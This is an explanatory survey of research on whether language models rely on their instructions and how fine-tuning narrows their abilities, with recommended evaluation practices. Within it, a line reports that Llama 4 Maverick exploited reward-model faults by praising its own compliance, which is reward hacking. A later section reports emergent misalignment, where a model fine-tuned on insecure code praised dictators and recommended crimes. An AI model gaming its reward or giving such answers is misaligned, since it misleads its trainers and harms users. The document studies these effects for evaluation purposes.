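If a model does well even when the instruction asks for something else, it must be getting the task from somewhere other than the instruction. Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, tested this with natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), an unseen task for the T0 models. Webson and Pavlick wrote more than 30 templates of five kinds:

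| Kind of template | Example of the text added to the two sentences |
| --- | --- |
| Proper | "Are we justified in saying that…?" |
| Moderately misleading | "Can that be paraphrased as…?" |
| Extremely misleading | "Is this a sports news?" |
| Irrelevant | A remark about boiling fish flakes for stock |
| Empty | No added text |

They used likelihood scoring with only "yes" and "no" as options, so learning the format couldn't raise the score.

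T0++, the version trained on the most datasets, gave the correct inference answer 78% of the time with a proper template. Its answers matched the correct inference answers just as often when the prompt instead asked "Is that grammatically correct?" All the test sentences are grammatical, so a model that followed this instruction would always say "yes", which would match the inference answers for only 52.7% of the pairs. To reach 78%, T0++ must have said "no" to at least 25.3% of the pairs, so it got at least a quarter of the grammar questions wrong.

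T0++ still scored 72% when the instruction was an irrelevant remark about how annoying inflections are. Webson and Pavlick find it hard to imagine a person doing so well, but I am less sure. Someone shown two related statements and asked for a yes or no might well guess that the question is whether one supports the other. The misleading templates are stronger evidence because they ask for a different answer, so a model that gives the original answer has not followed the instruction.

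Results from single prompts can be misleading, so Webson and Pavlick also compared the average scores for each kind of template. Without labelled examples, proper templates significantly outperformed only the empty ones on the 3-billion-parameter T0. On the 11-billion-parameter T0, they also outperformed the irrelevant and extremely misleading templates. On T0++, which is the same size, they outperformed all four other kinds. Larger models with more varied training were more sensitive to what the instruction meant, although some bad prompts still worked as well as good ones.

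The choice of template affected performance less when the models could learn from labelled examples. With 16 examples, GPT-3 did about equally well with proper, misleading and irrelevant templates. This result is weaker evidence about unseen instructions, because the examples show which task to do.

An evaluator can build a stricter test by giving the model each input twice, with instructions that require different responses. For example, the evaluator might ask for a two-sentence summary of a letter the first time and a list of every date in it the second. The model passes an item only if both responses are right. A model that infers the task from the letter alone will give much the same response twice, so it can't pass.

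### Instruction following without instructions in training

Even a model that passes such a test may not have learned to do so from the instruction data. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B on the 1,030 responses in LIMA, a small instruction dataset, but left the instructions blank. In this "response tuning", the model never sees which request a response answers.

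A model judge then compared the results with those of a model tuned on the full pairs. A win rate of 50% would mean that the two models were equally good. The response-tuned model won 43.3% of its comparisons, and the base model won 2.4%.

Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the base model already links requests to suitable responses. They tested this by taking two instructions with their responses and checking whether:

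p(response | instruction) > p(other response | instruction)

The base Llama model ranked the right response above the wrong one for 80.4% of pairs, and the instruction-tuned model did so for 77.4%. However, the base model may rank text that isn't a response above both. Response tuning makes response-like text more probable in general, and the existing ranking then favours the suitable response.

The responses don't even have to suit the requests in the test. Hewitt and colleagues trained models on one narrow task at a time, with these win rates against the instruction-tuned versions:

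| Training | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (base model) | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| School mathematics | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |
| Varied responses, no instructions | 43.3% | 43.7% |

When asked how US states got their names, the model trained on poems explained it in prose. The model trained on mathematics also answered ordinary questions, but often ended its answers with "####1", because its training answers had ended with four hashes and a number. Only the model trained on chess failed, replying to almost everything with a list of moves.

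Finally, Hewitt and colleagues left Llama untrained and adjusted its probabilities with three hand-written rules. For each possible next token *w* after the text *x*:

p(w | x) = p_base(w | x) × p_rules(w | x) / Z(x)

Here *Z* rescales the results to add up to 1. The rules make the response more likely to end as it gets longer, change the probabilities of 15 tokens, and penalise tokens the response has already used. One of the probability changes makes "I" less likely, because the base model often used it to begin a mistaken refusal. With all three rules, Llama won 24.4% of the comparisons, about as many as the best narrowly trained version. Dropping any one rule cut the rate to between 10.4% and 16.3%.

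#### What a dataset can take credit for

These results weaken any claim that a dataset "taught" a model to follow instructions. An instruction-tuned model would score 50% against an equally good model, 47.6 points more than the base Llama model scores. Response tuning achieves 40.9 points of that gain, or 86%, and the three rules achieve 46%. These shares are rough because equal differences in win rate don't always represent equal improvements. Still, a developer who compared the tuned model only with the base model would attribute the whole gain to the pairs of instructions and responses. To support the claim that the dataset taught instruction following, a developer should also show that training on the full dataset beats training on its responses alone. Otherwise the dataset may mostly have brought out an ability the model already had.

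These results only cover modest instruction following, though, because the judge compares answers to fairly ordinary requests. A model can win by staying on topic and stopping in time. Hewitt and colleagues didn't test whether response tuning helps a model write exactly nine words or avoid repeating a word. The stray "####1" suggests that narrow training can leave habits that would break such constraints.

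The base models may also have learned from instruction data during pretraining. Hewitt and colleagues included OLMo-7B because its developers had not deliberately added any, and its results were similar. They also conclude that a model tuned for one task may behave as a general assistant when a user asks for something else, so developers should test its safety as if it were one.

### Varied training data as a cause of generalisation

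Since pretraining supplies so much, a pretrained model is a poor subject for studying how the ability to follow instructions arises. Zhang, Wang and Charton (2025), in *Diversification Catalyzes Language Models' Instruction Generalization To Unseen Semantics*, therefore trained small models from scratch on strings of letters, where knowledge of the world is no help. The instruction is a rule for replacing one string with another, and the model must apply it to the first match in the input. For example, with the rule aa → bac and the input caaba:

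1. Find the first "aa": c**aa**ba.
2. Replace it with "bac": c**bac**ba.
3. Write the result: cbacba.

With the rule ba → d, the same input becomes caad. With bb → a, the input stays the same because it has no "bb". The input alone doesn't determine the answer, so a model can't succeed by guessing the task from it.

Zhang and colleagues kept the training set at a million examples and varied the number of rules. Models trained on fewer than 300 rules failed on unseen ones, however many examples they had of each. Models trained on more than 1,000 generalised well, even with very few examples per rule. When some rules didn't match their inputs, so that the model also had to recognise when to do nothing, about 400 rules were enough. The threshold is uncertain, since the paper gives the minimum as 300 in one place and 500 in another. The models were also tiny by current standards. *Only-IF* (2024),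 an earlier version of the paper, describes them as six-layer GPT-2 models.

Training on many rules didn't help if the rules were all alike. In one experiment, the training rules used only strings with a regular structure, such as "aaabbbccc", where each letter appears three times. Models trained on one such structure failed on less regular strings. Mixing several structures helped, but only when there were enough different rules.

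The inputs have to vary as well. In *From Symbolic Tasks to Code Generation* (2024), a paper on the same task, models trained on 1,000 rules scored only 41% when the string to replace appeared exactly once in every training input. The test inputs contained it between one and 20 times. Models trained on a wider range of counts scored much higher.

Because the training set stayed the same size, these experiments are good evidence that variety causes generalisation, at least for string rewriting. Zhang and colleagues then gave a pretrained model, Mistral-7B, algebraic rules such as a² − b² = (a + b)(a − b) to apply to longer expressions. With 50,000 training examples in every case, raising the number of rules from 10 to 40 increased accuracy on unseen rules from 44% to 80% for simpler expressions and from 33% to 58% for more complex ones. Mistral had probably met many such identities in pretraining,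 so prior knowledge of them may have helped.

Their results with ordinary instruction data are harder to interpret. These are Mistral's IFEval scores after training on different mixtures:

| Training data | IFEval |
| --- | --- |
| 20,000 reasoning problems | 25.3 |
| 80,000 reasoning problems | 24.7 |
| 10,000 reasoning problems and 10,000 examples from OpenOrca | 43.9 |
| 10,000 reasoning problems and 10,000 examples from Alpaca | 36.4 |

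Using four times as many reasoning problems made no difference to the IFEval score, while replacing half of the smaller set with general instructions from OpenOrca and Alpaca raised it by 11 to 19 points. But these instructions are also more similar to IFEval's everyday requests than mathematics and programming problems are, so the gain could come from that similarity as much as from variety.

An experiment on programming avoids this problem because the added data are less like the test. Replacing 2,000 of 20,000 programming examples with Alpaca's general instructions raised a DeepSeek model's average score on coding tests from 64.2 to 67.1. Training on 75,000 programming examples gave a slightly lower score of 66.4. Replacing 5,000 of the 20,000 examples gave only 64.5, so the model still needed enough programming examples.

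Different starting points explain most of the apparent conflict between these findings and those of Hewitt and colleagues, whose models learned to answer all sorts of requests from poems alone. A model trained from scratch has to learn from its examples how to apply a rule, and if there are too few rules, it can memorise them instead. Llama had already been trained on a large and varied collection of text, so the poems only had to change what kind of text it produced. Training data must be varied at some stage, but a failure to generalise after tuning on narrow data could mean either that the base model lacked the ability or that the tuning suppressed it.

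### Reward models that learn a proxy

The same problem affects reward models, which learn from pairs of responses to score the better one higher. If the response that follows the instruction is also more helpful and natural in every training pair, the reward model can learn to get every pair right by recognising any one of these qualities.

*Generalization Analogies* (Clymer, Baker and colleagues, 2023) presents 69 tests of what reward models learn. Each test trains a model on one kind of instruction and tests it on another, where it must choose which of two responses follows the instruction better. Some tests pair very different datasets. For example, LLaMA-30B, trained to judge Python programs, chose the better answer to US history questions 84% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

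Other tests separate instruction following from qualities that usually accompany it. In a simplified example, the user asks for an animal that barks and forbids capital letters, but mentions that a reply in capitals would earn $100. Reward models trained on ordinary requests often gave the higher score to the reply that broke the instruction. They also gave higher scores to correct answers when the instruction asked for wrong ones. The success with history questions therefore doesn't show that the models had learned to judge whether a response follows the instruction.

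Clymer and colleagues looked for what the reward models had learned instead. One candidate was each response's probability under the base model. The reward model's choices agreed with that measure on 70% of the test items but were correct on only 66%. However, models trained on data where probability was a better guide to the right answer were only slightly more likely to make the mistakes that come from choosing the more probable response. Clymer and colleagues think the models may have learned to favour features common in internet text, such as a helpful or agreeable persona, but call the evidence for this weak.

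They collected 15 of the hardest tests in a benchmark called GENIES. Its score takes account of what the model could do before and what it could do with direct practice:

differential elicitation = (S − Z) / T

*S* is accuracy after training on the original data, *Z* is the accuracy of picking the response to which the base model assigns a higher probability, and *T* is accuracy after training on the test's own kind of data. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 4%, and the highest possible score was about 48%. The best method, which searches for a direction in the model's internal activations that separates good responses from bad ones, scored 12% and was close to or below chance on six of the 15 tests. When training and test data were of the same kind, average accuracy was 94% for ordinary fine-tuning and 86% for the activation method. Choosing a reward model by its accuracy on familiar data would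 therefore have favoured ordinary fine-tuning, which generalised less well.

These scores are low partly because Clymer and colleagues chose the 15 tests by looking for ones on which ordinary fine-tuning did badly. They also tested only reward models, and a model that writes responses may generalise differently. But such a model can learn to exploit the faults in a reward model it is trained against, as Llama 4 Maverick did when it praised its own compliance.

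### What the older results leave open

Kung and Peng tested no model larger than 7 billion parameters and none trained with reinforcement learning. Hewitt and colleagues used models of the same size. Current assistants are much larger and have also had preference tuning and reinforcement learning, so they may not answer a question about grammar as T0++ did.

There is some reason to expect newer models to make more use of the instruction. T0++ was already more sensitive to it than smaller or less broadly trained models, and high scores on IFBench are hard to explain by guessing because its constraints are so unusual. But GENIES found that larger reward models did better on distant subjects and no better, on average, on tests that separate instruction following from the features that usually accompany it. More recently, Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Task Knowledge Injection via Interpolations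 and Reinstatement for Large Language Model Generalization*, attribute weak performance on unseen tasks to shortcuts, in the form of spurious correlations between inputs and answers that models learn during instruction tuning.

Some of the controls have become harder to interpret because the midtraining of some base models, such as Olmo 3, included instruction data. Response tuning would probably work even better on such a model, but an evaluator would learn little from that about what plain text prediction teaches. To find that out, they would need a base model trained without instruction data at any stage.

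Reinforcement learning needs its own control. One option is to train a second model on the same prompts but reward it for meeting constraints that it can't see because they come from other prompts. If its score on unseen constraints rises as much as the first model's, the first model's gain came from something other than using the instruction, such as tidier responses. Qwen3-8B-Base improved on IFEval from training on mathematics alone, which suggests that this effect can be large enough to matter.

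## Choosing tests that can reveal narrowing

Training that teaches a model to use its instructions can also make it worse at other things. An evaluator will find this damage only with a test that covers the affected ability and uses a score sensitive to the change. One test can therefore show almost no harm while another shows a collapse in the same fine-tuned model.

### Short answers after training on facts

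One experiment produced exactly this contrast. The researchers behind *InstructReplay* studied a common use of fine-tuning, which is to teach an existing assistant new facts. They took three small instruction-tuned models, SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, and trained each on 9,600 question-answer pairs about energy and engineering. They trained fresh copies on another 9,600 pairs from biomedical articles, all published after the three models' release. They then compared the six fine-tuned models with the originals:

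| Test | How the model answers | Average change, in points | Median response before, in words | Median response after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IFEval | Writes a response | −44.9 | 190 | 20 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | Writes a solution | −28.0 | 242 | 42 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Writes its reasoning and an answer | −36.0 | 122 | 54 |
| HumanEval+ (short Python functions) | Writes code | −30.5 | 46 | 23 |
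| MMLU | Likelihood scoring of listed options | −0.4 | – | – |

Scores on the four tests that required writing fell by 35 points on average. MMLU scores changed by no more than three points in any of the six cases, so a developer who ran only MMLU would have concluded that the training was harmless.

One IFEval prompt asks for a letter to a friend, all in lower case, urging them to vote. The original SmolLM3 wrote 155 words, beginning "dear [friend's name], i hope this letter finds you well". After biomedical training, its whole response was "Please go and vote in the upcoming election." The response was still about voting, but it was not a letter, and the capital P broke the lower-case constraint. The training answers explain the change, because they averaged about 30 tokens, whereas the original models' responses to general instructions averaged about 340.

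Brevity lowered the pass rate on IFEval's length constraints by only 11 points, perhaps because a very short response satisfies any upper limit. It lowered the pass rate by at least 55 points on constraints that required structure or particular content, such as a set format or ending.

Many of the failures on BIG-Bench Hard came from the form of the answer. The scoring program could not find an answer in 6% of the original models' responses and 45% of the fine-tuned models'. Among the responses it could read, accuracy fell from 76% to 64%, much less than the overall drop of 36 points. Evaluators should therefore count unreadable answers separately from wrong ones. The unreadable responses may have been to harder questions, so this comparison doesn't show exactly how much reasoning ability the models kept.

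Response length is also a warning sign that is easy to measure. Across 60 models adapted in different ways, those whose responses shrank most also tended to lose the most accuracy, with rank correlations between 0.77 and 0.84 on three tests. On questions the original model had answered correctly, the adapted models failed least often when their responses were within 25% of the original's length. Much longer responses also failed more often. Length is only a symptom, though, and one training variant lost 4.3 points even though its mathematics solutions stayed the same length.

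### What likelihood scoring leaves out

Likelihood scoring compares only the probabilities of the listed options, so it ignores everything else the model might write. Suppose, with invented numbers, that B is the correct option out of four and that fine-tuning has taught a model to begin every answer with a short sentence:

| Next token | Probability before | Probability after |
| --- | --- | --- |
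| A | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| C | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| D | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Anything else | 0.01 | 0.90 |

B has the highest probability of the four options in both columns, so the model gets full marks before and after training. But if it had to write its answer, it would begin with one of the four letters only 10% of the time after training. Likelihood scoring also doesn't require the model to reason over several sentences, keep to a format or stop at the right point, so it can't detect the loss of any of these abilities.

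The *InstructReplay* results don't prove that the scoring method alone explains the contrast. Unlike the other tests, MMLU mostly tests knowledge, and the researchers did not have the models write out their MMLU answers. The models may have retained knowledge better than mathematical or programming ability.

Shemla, Yakobe and colleagues (2026) supply part of the missing comparison in *Internalizing Tool Knowledge in Small Language Models via QLoRA Fine-Tuning*. They trained two models to plan the use of a fixed set of industrial maintenance tools, so that the prompt no longer had to describe the tools. The training used about 1,700 examples and updated only a small set of added weights. On 100 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, accuracy fell from 84% to 67% for Gemma 4 E4B and from 75% to 46% for Qwen3-4B.

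Shemla and colleagues detected narrowing with multiple-choice questions, but they asked the models to reason step by step and write a final letter, then had another model grade the answer. Their results therefore fit with *InstructReplay*'s if what matters is whether the model has to write, rather than whether the questions list options. The evidence is limited because most of their results come from single training runs and the training data were very different from short factual answers.

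Likelihood scores can fall too. In one variant of the *InstructReplay* experiment, SmolLM3 also trained on general instructions with answers taken from an existing dataset, and its MMLU score dropped by 18.2 points in one domain and 12.3 in the other. Many of these answers opened with an empty reasoning block, but removing the blocks and retraining did not restore the score, and the researchers could not identify the cause. A fall in a likelihood score is therefore a warning, but a stable score is weak evidence of how well the model writes.

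The most informative test would score the same model on the same questions with both methods. If only the score for written answers falls, the model probably still has the knowledge but no longer answers in the expected way. If both scores fall, the damage extends beyond the form of its answers.

### Measuring what a model gains and loses

A fine-tuned model that has lost nothing may also have learned nothing, so *InstructReplay* measures both sides. To measure learning, the researchers asked 512 questions about the taught facts in new wording. Three judge models compared each answer with a card listing the essential facts, and an answer counted if at least two judges found all of them. If *C* is the number of such answers after training and C₀ the number before:

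acquisition A = 100 × (C − C₀) / 512

To measure forgetting, they averaged the losses on the five general tests, where Gₖ is the score on test *k* after training and Gₖ⁰ the score before:

forgetting F = ⅕ × Σₖ max(0, Gₖ⁰ − Gₖ)

The "max" prevents an improvement on one test from cancelling a loss on another. Gains and losses on different questions within the same test still cancel, and only an item-by-item count can correct for this.

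SmolLM3's biomedical training caused the most forgetting of the six cases. The last column shows the result of the researchers' proposed remedy.

| SmolLM3, biomedical facts | Before | After standard SFT | After SFT with replay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Taught facts answered correctly | 16.2% | 37.1% | 38.7% |
| IFEval | 70.8% | 9.2% | 67.5% |
| MATH-500 | 71.0% | 26.0% | 71.0% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 73.7% | 18.1% | 66.7% |
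| HumanEval+ | 51.6% | 0.0% | 40.6% |
| MMLU | 59.3% | 58.2% | 59.6% |
| **Forgetting F, in points** | – | 43.0 | 4.3 |

#### Replaying the model's own answers

The remedy is for the original model to answer 9,600 general instructions once, before training. During training, each step then combines new facts with some of these saved answers:

total loss = loss on the new facts + 0.25 × replay loss

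The replay loss grows as the model's next-token probabilities on the saved answers move away from the original model's. Training can therefore change the model's biomedical knowledge, but the loss penalizes changes in its responses to ordinary requests.

Over all six cases, replay cut average forgetting from 28.1 points to 2.4, and the models learned as many facts as before. The researchers also varied what they replayed:

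| Text on which training held the model to earlier behaviour | Change in IFEval | Forgetting F | Acquisition A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (standard SFT) | −44.9 | 28.1 | 15.2 |
| The new factual answers themselves | −43.3 | 20.6 | 14.0 |
| Text the model generated without any request | −14.2 | 9.2 | 15.6 |
| Dataset answers to general instructions | −7.4 | 7.5 | 15.7 |
| The model's own answers to general instructions | −2.6 | 2.4 | 15.5 |

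Every version learned a similar amount, so the differences in forgetting are easy to interpret. Holding the model steady on short factual answers barely protected its IFEval score, because those answers contain none of the behaviour that IFEval tests. The researchers used a slightly different replay loss for the row with dataset answers, but this matters little. Forgetting was still only 3.1 points when they used that loss with the model's own answers.

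The repair may be less general than it appears from the figures. The replayed instructions covered instruction following, academic questions, mathematics, code and translation, and the general tests covered mostly the same areas. The researchers did not check whether replay protected abilities outside these areas, such as safe behaviour or handling long documents. A developer who uses replay should therefore include some tests of abilities that the replayed instructions don't cover. All three models were also small, with about four billion parameters or fewer.

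### A wider set of tests

Having the model write its answers isn't enough if the tests cover too few abilities. Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026), in *CapTrack*, fine-tuned seven instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on legal and medical data. They measured the effects with 28 existing benchmarks, some of which they adapted, and sorted the abilities into three groups:

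| Group | What it covers | Examples of tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the model can do | Knowledge, reasoning, use of a supplied text, and stability across wordings and languages | MMLU-Pro; mathematics problems in ten languages |
| What it does by default | Whether it answers or refuses, how much it covers, and how long and how formatted its answers are | Harmful requests; open questions that need an explanation |
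| How it carries out instructions | Constraints, output formats, tools, conversations, long inputs and citations | IFEval; answers in a required JSON structure |

The results are changes relative to the model's starting score:

relative change = 100 × (after − before) / before

A fall from 70 to 58.5 is therefore a change of −16.4%, although it amounts to 11.5 points.

An 80-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model got worse at multilingual tasks after training on legal data. Its MMLU-Pro score rose by 0.4% and its IFEval score by 0.7%, so developers who ran only these two tests, the ones they run most often, would have seen no sign of a problem. Neither test included tasks in other languages. The scoring method can't explain why MMLU-Pro missed the decline, because the model wrote its answers to that test as well.

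The effects of SFT on legal data also differed greatly between model families. These are averages over the models in each family:

| Relative change after SFT | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Following instructions | −2.1% | −13.5% | −2.9% |
| Share of the expected content covered | −0.9% | −14.1% | −18.5% |
| Length of responses | −3.4% | −35.8% | −39.3% |
| Use of bullets, tables and emojis | −6.9% | −41.3% | −46.5% |

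Gemma followed instructions nearly as well as before, but its answers became much shorter and left out more of what they should have contained. A developer who tested only instruction following would have noticed the damage to Llama but missed it in Gemma. Larger models were not consistently less damaged. Only citation showed a clear trend with size, with smaller models losing more.

A good score on one test is also a poor predictor of scores on the others. When Thede and colleagues compared changes in different abilities across their models and training methods, the typical rank correlation was only 0.21 in absolute value. Averaging over all the tests also hides losses, since models with almost no change on average often had substantial losses in one group of tests.

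Some of these changes may be welcome. A lawyer may prefer a shorter answer with no emojis, and Thede and colleagues stress that a change in default behaviour isn't necessarily damage. The fall in coverage is harder to defend, because the answers omitted relevant content. Evaluators should decide which defaults they want to keep before training, or they will be tempted to call every change an improvement.

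Narrowing also occurred with general training data. Thede and colleagues repeated the training after replacing the legal mixture with the same amount of general data from Tülu 3. This reduced some losses and increased others. Developers therefore need to look for narrowing even when their training set is broad.

### SFT compared with DPO

In the CapTrack experiments, DPO did much less damage than SFT. Llama's reasoning score fell by 8.2% after SFT on legal data and by 1.2% after DPO. In multilingual tests, SFT caused losses of up to 29.4%, compared with about 9% for DPO. DPO also shortened responses less, by no more than 6.7%.

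The DPO loss suggests a reason. If y⁺ is the better response to a prompt *x*, y⁻ the worse one, and p₀ gives the probabilities of the model before training:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(p(y⁺ | x) / p₀(y⁺ | x)) − log(p(y⁻ | x) / p₀(y⁻ | x))])

Here β is a constant and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The formula measures every change from the starting model. Once the trained model favours y⁺ clearly more than the starting model did, further change barely reduces the loss. The SFT loss has no p₀, so training keeps making the given response more likely, however different it is from what the model would have written.

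In the main comparison, SFT and DPO also differed in data and settings. SFT used 60,000 examples and DPO 126,000, and the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, was five times as high for SFT. Thede and colleagues therefore ran another comparison with the same amount of data, share of legal material and learning rate for both. In that comparison, the average loss was about 12.7% for SFT and 2.7% for DPO.

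Matching the learning rate doesn't guarantee that both methods learn the same amount, so DPO might have lost less partly because it learned less. But for the main runs, Thede and colleagues chose learning rates to give comparable performance on the legal and medical tasks, and DPO still lost less. The two comparisons have different weaknesses but give the same result, which is fairly good evidence that DPO narrows a model less than SFT, at least when the model has already had instruction tuning.

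Running DPO after SFT can also repair some of the damage. Llama's drop in instruction following shrank from 13.5% to 1.7%, and its coverage rose from 14.1% below the starting level to 4.8% above it.

DPO can still make a model less safe. After DPO on legal data, Llama's score for refusing unsafe requests fell by 7.1% and Qwen's by 1.1%. Tülu 3's safety average also fell during DPO. A developer who switches from SFT to DPO to avoid narrowing still needs to test safety.

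Thede and colleagues also trained three medium-sized models with a form of reinforcement learning that used a learned reward model for legal answers. Average losses were about 4%, close to those from DPO. Llama lost more than that in following instructions and keeping to required formats, which again was not visible in the average.

### Requests that combine the new skill with an old one

Users rarely separate a specialised task from everything else they want. They might ask a mathematics model for an answer in lower case, or describe a meal to a nutrition model in French. Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested such combinations on 19 fine-tuned models and their parents, meaning the models from which developers had fine-tuned them. These are the averages for eight mathematics models:

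| Test | Parent models | Fine-tuned models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 11.3% | 56.0% |
| IFEval | 71.3% | 52.7% |
| MathIF, correct answers | 40.6% | 65.0% |
| MathIF, constraints met | 50.1% | 21.3% |

MathIF, which adds constraints to mathematics problems, revealed more damage than IFEval. The fine-tuned models kept 74% of their parent models' score on IFEval but only 43% on MathIF. One model found the right remainder for a polynomial but called it "R" when the user had asked for lower case only. Short training answers are unlikely to be the cause, because these models had trained on worked mathematical reasoning. Which habit overrides an instruction depends on the training data, so an evaluator shouldn't look only for overly short responses.

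These separate averages don't show which group was more useful to someone who needs correct answers that also meet the constraints. The fine-tuned models gave such an answer for at most 21.3% of the problems and the parent models for at most 40.6%, but the true figure for either group could be far lower.

Tang and colleagues trained the three nutrition models to estimate nutritional values from meal descriptions in English. They then tested the models on descriptions in other languages, with a request to reply in the same language. The estimates were better than the parent models', but the share of replies in the right language fell from 77.3% to 1.9%. The parent models recognised when a message wasn't about food 98.8% of the time, compared with 22.6% for the fine-tuned models, one of which assigned a carbohydrate value to "Hello, world!". A test set limited to English meal descriptions would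 have shown only the improvement.

Tang and colleagues' remedy needs no further training. The fine-tuned model answers first, and the model it was fine-tuned from then writes the final response with that answer in its prompt. On MathIF, this gave 64.0% correct answers and met the constraints 45.8% of the time, close to the better of the two models on each measure. However, every request needs two models and two responses.

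### Changes in conduct

Tests of ability miss some kinds of damage. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes how Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a well-behaved model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code, an effect known as emergent misalignment. The effect largely disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course. Tests of mathematics, knowledge or word limits don't include requests for opinions or advice, so a model could do well on all of them and still behave this way. Even in tests of conduct, the results depend on the choice of questions. The model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions but only 6% of the time on 48 questions the researchers had fixed in advance. The size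 and pattern of the effect also vary between models. When Nadaf trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, insecure code led to misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time and the security-course version 4.5% to 8.0%, whereas in the original experiment insecure code had the larger effect.

### A minimum set of tests

A developer who fine-tunes a general assistant for one purpose could start with these eight tests:

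| Test | What to record | Reason to include it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New items from the target task | Accuracy | Without the gain, nobody can judge whether a loss was worth it |
| The target task with an added constraint or in another language | Share of responses that are right on both counts | A model can improve at the task and ignore the rest of the request |
| Ordinary requests with unfamiliar constraints | Prompt-level accuracy, with separate scores for each kind of constraint | Short answers can pass length limits and fail almost everything else |
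| Mathematics or reasoning with written working | Accuracy, and the share of answers that the scoring program can't read | A wrong form needs a different remedy from wrong reasoning |
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions | Likelihood score and written score | A gap between the two suggests that the knowledge has survived |
| Open requests, such as a letter or an explanation | Content covered, median length, and preference against the original model's response | Constraint checks don't notice missing content |
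| Conversations of several turns | Share of earlier instructions that the model still follows | Llama's multi-turn score fell by 16.6% after SFT on legal data |
| Requests unrelated to the target task, including unclear and harmful ones | Refusals, harmful answers, and attempts to do the target task anyway | A change in conduct may not affect any accuracy score |

The last row should include open questions about values and advice, because emergent misalignment appears in the answers. An assistant that uses tools, handles long documents or cites sources also needs a test for each of those tasks.

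The evaluator should run every test on the model before and after fine-tuning, with the same prompts and settings. The report should give each result separately and state the largest drop, since a small average drop can obscure a large one on a single test. After biomedical training with replay, for instance, SmolLM3 lost 4.3 points on average but 10.9 on programming.

Small test sets can catch a collapse but can easily miss a modest decline. *InstructReplay* used 120 IFEval prompts and only 64 programming problems, each worth 1.6 points. At an accuracy of 70%, a score from 100 items has a standard error of about 4.6 points. Detecting a three-point loss takes a thousand items or more, unless the same items give very consistent results before and after training.

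Developers who use these tests to choose a remedy should keep at least two of the eight out of that process, preferably ones that differ from any general data in the training mix.

### Comparing methods at equal gain

A training method can look safe because it hardly changed the model. These are averages over the six *InstructReplay* cases:

| Method | Facts learned (A) | Forgetting (F) |
| --- | --- | --- |
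| Standard SFT | 15.2 | 28.1 |
| LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights | 5.1 | 13.7 |
| RAFT, which rewrites the training answers and limits drift from the original model | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| Replay of the model's own answers | 15.5 | 2.4 |

Models trained with LoRA forgot half as much as those trained with standard SFT, but learned only a third as much. They lost 2.7 points for every point learned, compared with 1.8 for standard SFT. Losses don't necessarily grow in proportion to learning, so these ratios can't show which method would be better if both sets of models had learned the same amount. Models trained with the other three methods learned nearly equal amounts, so their forgetting can be compared fairly.

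Thede and colleagues found the same trade-off when they varied how many weights LoRA trained on legal data. Training more weights improved legal performance but increased the losses elsewhere. When they averaged the fine-tuned model's weights with the original's, giving the original a larger share reduced both the legal gain and the losses elsewhere. A developer could therefore choose settings that make either method appear to cause little damage or to improve legal performance substantially.

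Evaluators should therefore compare methods at the same gain on the target task:

1. Choose a gain that the methods can plausibly reach, and measure it on items kept out of training.
2. Train with each method at several learning rates, and save the model at regular intervals.
3. For each method, pick the saved model whose gain is closest to the chosen one, without looking at the other tests.
4. Run the other tests on the selected models, and repeat the training with different random seeds if the differences are small.

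If the ranking of methods might depend on the target-task gain chosen for the comparison, the evaluator can repeat it at a lower and a higher gain. A method that never reaches the required gain has failed at the target task, even if the model forgot little.

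## Counting what was lost and testing whether it can be recovered

Comparing methods at the same gain also requires an accurate count of the losses, and average accuracy can hide most of them. In *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on 256 medical exam questions and tested it on four other tasks. On average, 3.56% of the answers changed from right to wrong and 3.61% from wrong to right, so accuracy rose by only 0.05 percentage points.

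Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* that gains on some factual questions don't make up for losses on others, because the questions aren't interchangeable. Knowing one US president, for example, doesn't compensate for forgetting another. The paper therefore compares the model's answers to each question before and after training.

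### Forgetting, question by question

For a test with *N* questions:

forgetting F = (questions right before and wrong after) / N

backward transfer BT = (questions wrong before and right after) / N

The change in accuracy is BT − F. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions with four options each, and a model gets 800 right before fine-tuning and 760 after:

| | Right after | Wrong after | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
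| Right before | 710 | 90 | 800 |
| Wrong before | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| Total | 760 | 240 | 1,000 |

Accuracy fell by four points, which is the difference between 9% forgetting and 5% backward transfer. Cho and colleagues report a related figure, retention, the share of originally correct answers that are still correct. Here it is 710 out of 800, or 88.75%.

Some of the 90 lost answers may have been lucky guesses. Harmon and colleagues correct for this by assuming that a model either knows an answer or picks one of the *k* options at random. With four options, three out of four guesses are wrong. The 200 wrong answers before training therefore imply about 267 guesses, of which 67 were right by luck. If *a* is accuracy before training and *b* is accuracy after:

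chance term = (1 − a) / (k − 1) × (1 − b)

corrected forgetting = max(F − chance term, 0)

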